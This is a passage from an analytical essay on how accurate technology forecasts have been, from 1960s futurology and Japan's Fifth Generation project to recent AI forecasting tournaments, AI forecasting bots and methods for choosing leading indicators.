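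Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen. If they had given every innovation a 92% probability, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the score from giving each one 50%.

Accuracy varied a lot by field. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing already showed steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

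The same pattern appears in military forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 statements about 2020 from 1990s sources, including a novel, a magazine article and a think-tank report. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast got full marks if any country had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or put one into service, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

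Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a much lower one from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2010, the event had to happen between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though longer forecasts had a wider window.

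Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. A 2012 study for the US defence department by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, found that quantitative trend methods did better than expert opinion at predicting when things would happen, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

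### Extrapolating costs

The most careful test of trend extrapolation used costs, which leave less room for interpretation than a list of inventions. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant decline. For each past year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

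They worked with the natural logarithm of cost, y, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Their model is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ, where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it for τ years. If K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

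The first τ in the brackets reflects yearly shocks, which are permanent and so add up. The term τ²/m comes from estimating the slope imperfectly. The forecast error this causes grows in proportion to τ, so its square grows with τ², and more past data makes it smaller. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K as well, and it approaches 1 as m grows. With five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 for a one-year forecast and 60 for a ten-year forecast, so the typical error is five times as large at ten years.

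Actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this. For solar panels, they had 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. From those numbers, the price should fall to about 37% of its starting level in ten years, with a typical error of a factor of about two in either direction. That range is wide, but a buyer can still conclude that a large fall is likely.

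Farmer and Lafond chose the improving technologies by looking at the whole record, including the years to be forecast, which weakens the result. They left out nuclear electricity because its cost had not fallen, but a forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known to do that. They therefore found that steady improvement tends to continue in technologies that did improve over the long run, which doesn't help much in deciding which new technologies will do so.

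Farmer and Lafond did not need to know how products were made to forecast their costs. Their method is no use for structural forecasts, though, because a series of prices per watt does not record what a solar cell is made of.

A trend can help forecasters predict a change in design if they also know a limit of the current design. Chip makers raised clock speeds for decades until, around 2005, heat made further large increases impractical. Anyone who knew this and expected computing power to keep rising had reason to predict that processor design would change. They could not have predicted from the trend alone that manufacturers would put several processors on each chip.

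### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government backed a particular design. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a research institute in Tokyo called ICOT, led by the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, with engineers on loan from the country's large electronics companies. The government spent about 54 billion yen (about $400 million) on it over the next decade.

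People usually divided computers into four generations by their parts, from vacuum tubes through transistors to two stages of integrated circuit. Most machines in all four generations carried out one instruction after another. ICOT's fifth generation was to have a different architecture, with many processors working at once and a step of logical inference as the basic operation.

The plan relied on logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. For example, a rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer searches the recorded parent-child pairs for chains that fit the rule. Different processors can follow different chains, so logic programming seemed a natural way to program a parallel machine. It also suited expert systems, the leading commercial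 form of AI at the time, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules.

The planners combined this structural claim with performance forecasts. They wanted machines that could perform 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, when existing computers performed tens of thousands. They also wanted the machines to understand speech, answer questions from large stores of knowledge and translate between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy.

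By the mid-1980s there were several signs that the design might lose:

- **Ordinary computers ran logic programs well.** ICOT's first machine, a single-processor workstation called PSI, managed about 30,000 inferences a second in 1984. A good compiler for Prolog, the main logic language, already did about as well on a standard American mainframe. In 1983 David Warren had also published an efficient general scheme for running Prolog on conventional machines.
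- **Parallel computers didn't need logic.** In 1983 a group at Caltech linked 64 ordinary Intel processors into a machine called the Cosmic Cube, and Intel was selling a similar computer by 1985.
- **The language lost part of its appeal.** To control many processors, ICOT adopted a new kind of logic language around 1985. It no longer searched automatically through the alternatives, so programmers had to organise that work themselves.

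None of these signs was decisive. Warren's work also helped logic programming, and a new machine is often slow in its first version. The first sign deserved the most weight because special hardware's speed advantage was hard to keep. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, a special machine that starts ten times faster loses its lead in less than seven years, unless its makers improve it just as quickly. Makers of ordinary chips could spread the cost of each improvement over millions of buyers, while ICOT was building a few research machines.

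Britain and the United States, however, started large computing programmes of their own in 1983, partly in response to the project's ambition. These programmes showed how seriously officials took Japanese industry, but gave very little evidence about whether logic machines would work.

ICOT finished its parallel machines on schedule. The largest had 512 processors, and the best speeds were on the order of 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. But the machines had little software that people wanted to run, and the companies did not turn them into successful products. The goals for speech and translation were still far off. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone. In a follow-up that ran until 1995, researchers translated the project's parallel language into C so that programs written for the special machines could run on ordinary ones.

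Only part of the forecast came true. Modern AI runs on parallel hardware, and it translates and answers questions better than the planners hoped, though decades later. But it does this with neural networks and almost no logic programming. A lenient judge could give the project credit for predicting parallel hardware, but it was wrong about logic programming, the claim that distinguished it from other parallel computers.

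### Why the accuracy rates cannot be compared

Kott and Perconti scored the same 81 statements in three ways, and their results show how much the scoring rule matters. The average score was 0.76, 81% of the statements were at least half right, and 89% pointed to research areas that still looked promising. Their main rule also counted a forecast as a full success if the technology arrived many years early, whereas Fye and colleagues would have marked that forecast wrong. Comparing 76% with 14% therefore gives very little evidence about who forecast better.

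The statements also differ in difficulty. One of Kott and Perconti's was "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which few people in the 1990s would have disputed. Others contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on air or ground platforms, so one of the two was almost certain to be correct. Muehlhauser notes that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about Kahn and Wiener's innovations, so there is no baseline for judging how surprising the correct ones were.

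Kott and Perconti also removed statements that were too vague to assess. That was reasonable, but the remaining forecasts are clearer as a set than the ones readers had in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they regard as the more serious limitation. Survivorship bias can distort the record further, since people remember and republish forecasters who had a famous success.

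Two writers who tried to avoid that last problem still reached opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions. The research group Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and its last column counts every ambiguous case or near miss as wrong.

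| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Stricter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive and Heinlein's bad, and concluded that thoughtful people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He grants that many predictions were overconfident but treats this as a separate failing.

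The programmer Dan Luu, also writing in 2022, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read each prediction strictly as written. Only three had made enough precise predictions for him to calculate an accuracy rate: Patrick Dixon got 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu accused Karnofsky of overstating futurists' accuracy. Karnofsky left near misses out of the total instead of counting them as wrong, and Arb had accepted statements that something "may well" happen, which nothing could prove wrong.

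Luu is right about the near misses, but they explain only a small part of the gap. Even the stricter rates are several times higher than those of Luu's futurists, and Luu accepts that the three novelists did better. The rest of the gap probably comes from how bold and precise the predictions were, and from Luu's refusal to score some that Arb had marked as right. A forecaster can get almost any rate by choosing the questions. For example, Luu's best scorer, the economist Bryan Caplan, won 23 bets out of 23, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely claims.

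Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention, and thinks today's should do better than past ones because people put more work into them and state probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing if the forecaster has guessed the main input, and trusts detailed knowledge of the subject more. But Luu picked the successful experts from memory, after their predictions had come true. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with the outcomes and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to technical expertise. The case for experts is therefore weaker than Luu suggests.

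### Forecasts of form and forecasts of performance

None of these studies scored predictions about design separately from predictions about what a technology would do, so we can only compare the two through individual cases, of which solar power is the clearest. In every Japanese survey from 1987 to 2005, the experts predicted large-area solar cells that converted more than 20% of sunlight into electricity and were made of amorphous silicon, a cheap form of silicon without a regular crystal structure. The assessors in 2009 marked this as unrealised. Meanwhile, solar panels had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year on average since 1980, the trend that Farmer and Lafond extended. The ninth survey asked about cheap, large-area thin-film cells with at least 20% efficiency and no longer specified the material.

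In communications, too, the experts foresaw services better than the technologies that would deliver them. Each of the first five surveys included services over a network, such as booking hotels or searching an electronic library. People now do these things on the internet, which none of the surveys named. The experts in 1992 expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, and car navigation based on optical-fibre gyrocompasses. Drivers got satellite navigation instead. The panels gave the arrival of an alternative technology as a reason why about 30% of the unrealised topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys had not come true, most often in electronics and communications, the fields where forecasts of performance did best.

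Luu found a similar mistake in the work of Patrick Dixon, who was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Dixon misjudged what people would do with the savings.

Some forecasts of the form a technology would take did succeed. One of Kahn and Wiener's best-rated items was direct broadcasting from satellites to homes, a particular way of delivering television. Luu also credits Microsoft executives in the 1990s with seeing that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was. The executives knew the competing products in detail and were looking only a few years ahead, whereas Japan's experts were choosing between materials and standards ten or more years in advance.

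Forecasts of form are also likely to be less accurate because a forecast that names both a result and a design is right only if the result arrives and that design delivers it. If efficient, cheap solar cells have a 70% chance of arriving by a certain date, and three materials are equally likely to achieve this first, a forecast that names one of them has about a 23% chance of being right. *The Year 2000* handled this well in one of its best-rated items, which predicted cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Because of the "perhaps", a mistake about form would not have made the forecast of performance wrong, but nobody could score the part about design.

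## How forecasts of AI progress since 2022 have turned out

Since 2022, several groups have collected AI forecasts with deadlines and the written resolution criteria that most older technology forecasts lacked. Almost all were about performance. Forecasters usually erred by expecting too little progress, though some expected too much. Some poor forecasts will score well because of how the organisers worded the questions.

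### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

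AI surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
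| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities are less bad than they look. If each one is the chance of a result at least as good as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster's would average about 50% over many questions, because some results would fall near the top of the expected range and others near the bottom. By that standard, 24.6% is a moderate miss and 9.7% is a large one. The four results also shared a cause, the speed at which language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

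Although the experts did better on AI, the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' forecasts about climate technology help to explain this. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about their own subject as well as knowledge of it.

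Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and such questions favour simple rules. But a forecast of no change would have been wrong about all four AI results.

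### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts usually expected more progress. The experts' forecasts differed little by profession.

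Several of the panel's forecasts have already failed. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd, an AI writer and member of the panel (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

The median expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, about five years earlier than predicted. The test set was small, however, and GPT-5.2 solved five of its 15 problems.

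In August and September 2025, panellists answered the panel's best-known question by estimating the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

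On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was also proved with the help of AI in November 2026.

The 10% forecast for 2027 will nevertheless get an excellent score. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Under the question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as No. The panel's 10%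 will get a Brier score of 0.01, and Mayland's 2% a score of 0.0004. The 2030 question could also resolve as No, because the only earlier award, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication.

Forecasts about the mathematics itself were much worse. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5%. That was a serious error if the question was about finding a proof, but if the solution had to meet the Clay rules, even 5% was too high.

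LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Journalists later identified it as Navier–Stokes. One sceptical panellist instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from making a serious contribution to any of them. Hassabis had a commercial interest in his claim, but his forecast was much more accurate. Another company solved Navier–Stokes first, about two months after the date he had suggested.

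### How the panel changed its mind

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question for the first time. The question, first asked in 2025, had panellists rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level. These changes are modest after a year in which AI had passed several of the panel's forecasts years early.

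The same survey included a new question on artificial general intelligence, which the institute defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming they did, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because the 2050 median depends on that assumption, the experts' overall chance of agreement by 2050 works out at roughly 40%, which is half of 80%.

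Panellists also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter version of its usual measure. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some LEAP questions are easy to misread because panellists predict what the panel itself will think. In the founding paper, the average expert estimated that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" to describe progress by 2030, which can look like a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone who expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that the majority won't. After readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its text.

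Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made a larger revision in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they all now expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their main reason for the revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved to much shorter timelines in November.

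### Errors of pace and errors of structure

The failed forecasts above were all about what AI would achieve, so a system of any design could have proved them wrong. LEAP came closest to a question about structure when its panellists predicted which weaknesses the panel would still consider serious at the end of 2030. The median expert expected 55% of the panel to name metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own knowledge), 50% generalisation and only 20% memory. These predictions are about limits that developers might overcome with or without a new design.

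The panellists made structural claims in their written reasons. Many of those who gave low probabilities for the Millennium problems wrote that the existing kind of language model could not do such work, and some called for "entirely new architectures". Most of those who gave high probabilities thought that gradual improvements would be enough, together with tools such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. The second group was closer on the date. It was probably also closer on design, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI used a model that isn't available to the public. Many panellists forecast slower progress because of a belief about architecture, but nobody gave that belief a probability that others could score.

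Neither LEAP nor the scored AI results of the XPT can show whether anyone forecast the reasoning models of 2024. LEAP began after OpenAI had released o1. The XPT was early enough, but its scored AI results don't depend on a training method, so a participant who foresaw reasoning models would have got credit only for expecting higher scores. Other forecasters have acknowledged missing the change. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor reviews a 2023 prediction that models would still fail some word puzzles in 2025 that are easy for people. Taylor marks it as false and blames an underestimate of progress, "especially from reasoning models".

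A survey by the website AI Digest shows how much difference such a change can make. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this score was already above the median forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered later forecast much higher scores. The first group could already have known about the new training method from o1, but they underestimated how quickly it would raise scores.

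Other errors had no structural cause. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU in March 2023, a year and a half before o1, so XPT participants would have underestimated progress on that benchmark even without reasoning models. Todd also admits two mistakes of method. When it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second mistake was to think in percentage points when low scores were growing exponentially. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same growth rate would later take it from 10% to 20%, whereas adding two points gives only 12%.

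### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to be worth consulting. From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament for 173 forecasting bots on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus combined the leading bots' forecasts, did the same with the professionals', and compared the two teams on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

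Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The professionals also did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the teams' averages were close.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, shows a similar result. It includes questions that a program generates from data series, such as economic statistics, and questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions for the first time. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, with an interval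 from January 2026 to November 2027. That forecast was about four months too late, but July 2026 was well within its interval.

The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for the difficulty of newer questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, against 521 data questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result, adds that bots may copy the market prices they see. Its *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and those prices. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also argues that the resolved questions are mostly short-term.

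Both objections matter for structural claims. A question about which architecture developers will use in five years may have no market price to copy, and there are few past cases for calculating a base rate. Alexander reports that AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones, and that in November 2026 specialists still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. The systems' instructions can also favour the existing design. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most questions, but it lowers the probability a bot gives to a change of paradigm before the bot has looked at any evidence.

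Bots are more useful for the parts of a structural question that have precedents, such as whether a company will publish a model's weights by the date it promised. They can also show how much a forecast depends on the question's wording. In one afternoon, a bot can answer the question behind the Frankle–Rush wager under strict, middle and loose definitions of "transformer-like", whereas a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

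### Whom to ask, and whether to correct their answers

The recent trend is a good starting point for a question about pace, since neither individuals nor the median forecast beat trend extrapolation in the XPT. A forecaster who also wants people's judgement should ask a group and take the median. The group can mix specialists and superforecasters, and their professions matter little. Asking panellists for their reasons is more useful, because a low forecast may depend entirely on a belief that current architectures have reached a limit. The forecaster can then turn that belief into a separate question.

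People's views about the distant future are a poor basis for choosing forecasters. In the XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than people who expected it later.

Company leaders' forecasts about their own projects are useful because they know about work that outsiders can't see, but their dates need some adjustment. Todd's rule is that an event they expect in six months will take six to eighteen. The rule is based on one writer's review of 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it may underestimate delays in slower periods.

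The argument for correcting other people's forecasts upward is that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, even when they try not to. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had raised the figure in case progress had sped up. By March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five. That estimate was noisy, though, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

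The AI Digest survey is the best evidence against applying one general correction to all forecasts. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, with o3 included in the starting scores. The last column is the actual gain during 2025 divided by the gain the median respondent expected, so a number above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
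|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

The median ratio is 1.06, which would justify almost no correction. But on FrontierMath, AI took about a year to pass a level that LEAP's median expert expected to take more than four. AI Digest's respondents were a very different group from LEAP's experts. Half expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030, and most were early in AI-related careers. Even they were far too low on one question that was not about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

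Correcting for underestimation would have made some forecasts worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This doesn't show that they were overconfident, because the scenario described what they considered the single most likely course of events, and their median expectation was slower. But making the scenario's dates earlier would have increased its error.

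Any correction to a group's forecasts should therefore be based on that group's record on similar questions, and should stop once the group has adjusted. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting better afterwards. Adjusting those later forecasts again would correct for the same mistakes twice. Moving the expected date is also safer than multiplying a probability, which can easily give a result above 100%.

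These forecasting errors do not justify raising the probability that a new architecture will replace the transformer. People underestimated what AI systems would achieve, but much of the progress came from larger models and new training methods within the existing design. Fast progress may even make replacement less likely, because it gives companies less reason to risk switching to a new design. However, forecasters failed to predict reasoning models, so a forecaster who lists the ways developers might change their methods should reserve some probability for one that is not on the list.

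## Choosing leading indicators with experts

Nobody can score a structural claim with a 2030 deadline before 2030, but forecasters can use leading indicators to revise its probability sooner. These are observable events that tend to come before the predicted change. Specialists can suggest dozens in an afternoon, but it is harder to work out which ones are worth watching. Researchers have published two methods for this, one based on a map of dependencies and one based on probabilities.

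### Canaries on a causal map

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses the word "canaries" for early signs of important advances in AI. The name comes from the birds that coal miners used to take underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people. In the paper's method, a canary is a milestone on which many others depend.

The organisers first choose the event they want to be warned about, then ask experts from several fields what has to happen before it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers then turn each limit into a milestone.

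Next, the experts draw a causal map together. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B, but the organisers can choose a stricter meaning, for example that B is impossible without A. If the experts can't agree on an arrow, they vote.

Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that lie on the only route to something important (bottlenecks).

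Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant work. Their milestones came from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts, but they drew the arrows themselves. They found three candidate canaries:

- **Representations that allow variable binding**, meaning that the system can attach symbols to what it has learned and reuse them, as x can stand for any number.
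- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in new situations and update it.
- **Positing unobservables**, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

The table reproduces part of the map. Cremer and Whittlestone gave no test for any milestone, so the last column relies on judgement.

| Milestone | Depends on | State in December 2026 |
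|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Variable binding | Passed |
| Mathematical reasoning, including finding proofs | Variable binding | Passed, with proofs of famous open problems |
| Flexible memory | Variable binding | Disputable: models can retrieve and revise information in a long text or in saved notes |
| Acting where rewards are unclear and feedback is slow | Flexible memory | Partly passed: AI agents complete software tasks that take people many hours, but most have clear goals |
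| Reinterpreting old data without retraining from scratch | Flexible memory | Passed within a single session |
| Continual learning | Flexible memory | Not generally passed: developers usually fix a model's parameters before release |
| Causal reasoning | Positing unobservables | No agreed test |

AI systems can now handle both grammar and mathematical reasoning, as the map suggested they would, but observers got no warning from the canary, variable binding. Developers reached both capabilities with larger transformers and, for mathematics, reinforcement learning. Their networks may have learned something like variable binding along the way, but not as a separate step that an observer could have seen.

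Flexible memory is harder to judge. If saved notes and long texts count, models have passed this milestone, and continual learning has been slow to follow. If they don't count, agents have made progress on slow, unclear tasks without flexible memory. Neither case contradicts the map, because its arrows have no dates and mean only that one advance helps another. An arrow meaning "B will not happen before A" would have been a forecast, because it could have turned out to be wrong.

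Cremer and Whittlestone call their map far from definitive and say that a wider group of experts should test it. For structural claims, their advice on interviewing is more useful than the map. An engineer who trains models on long texts may have no special insight into when the field will abandon full attention. But the engineer can say at what length full attention takes too much compute and what kind of information linear attention loses. Both answers suggest checkable milestones.

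### Conditional trees

A causal map without probabilities can't help a forecaster choose between two canaries with five arrows each. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method that can, called a conditional tree. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A tree starts with the current probability that the answer to such an "ultimate question" is yes. It then branches on whether an earlier event happens, and each branch ends in a revised probability.

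Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction and then suggested events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially raise that probability. They did this for up to three successive dates, originally 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

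Few of the suggestions were precise enough to be judged true or false, so a separate team rewrote them as 75 forecasting questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each one, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to select 11 questions for closer study, including two drawn at random from the lower half as a check. They later restored two they had dropped. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in this longer round. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions.

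### What an indicator is worth

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about the claim from finding out whether the indicator happens. Write C for the claim and I for the indicator. The value of information is

VOI = P(I) × D(P(C|I), P(C)) + P(not I) × D(P(C|not I), P(C)),

where P(C|I) is the probability of the claim if the indicator happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

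D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

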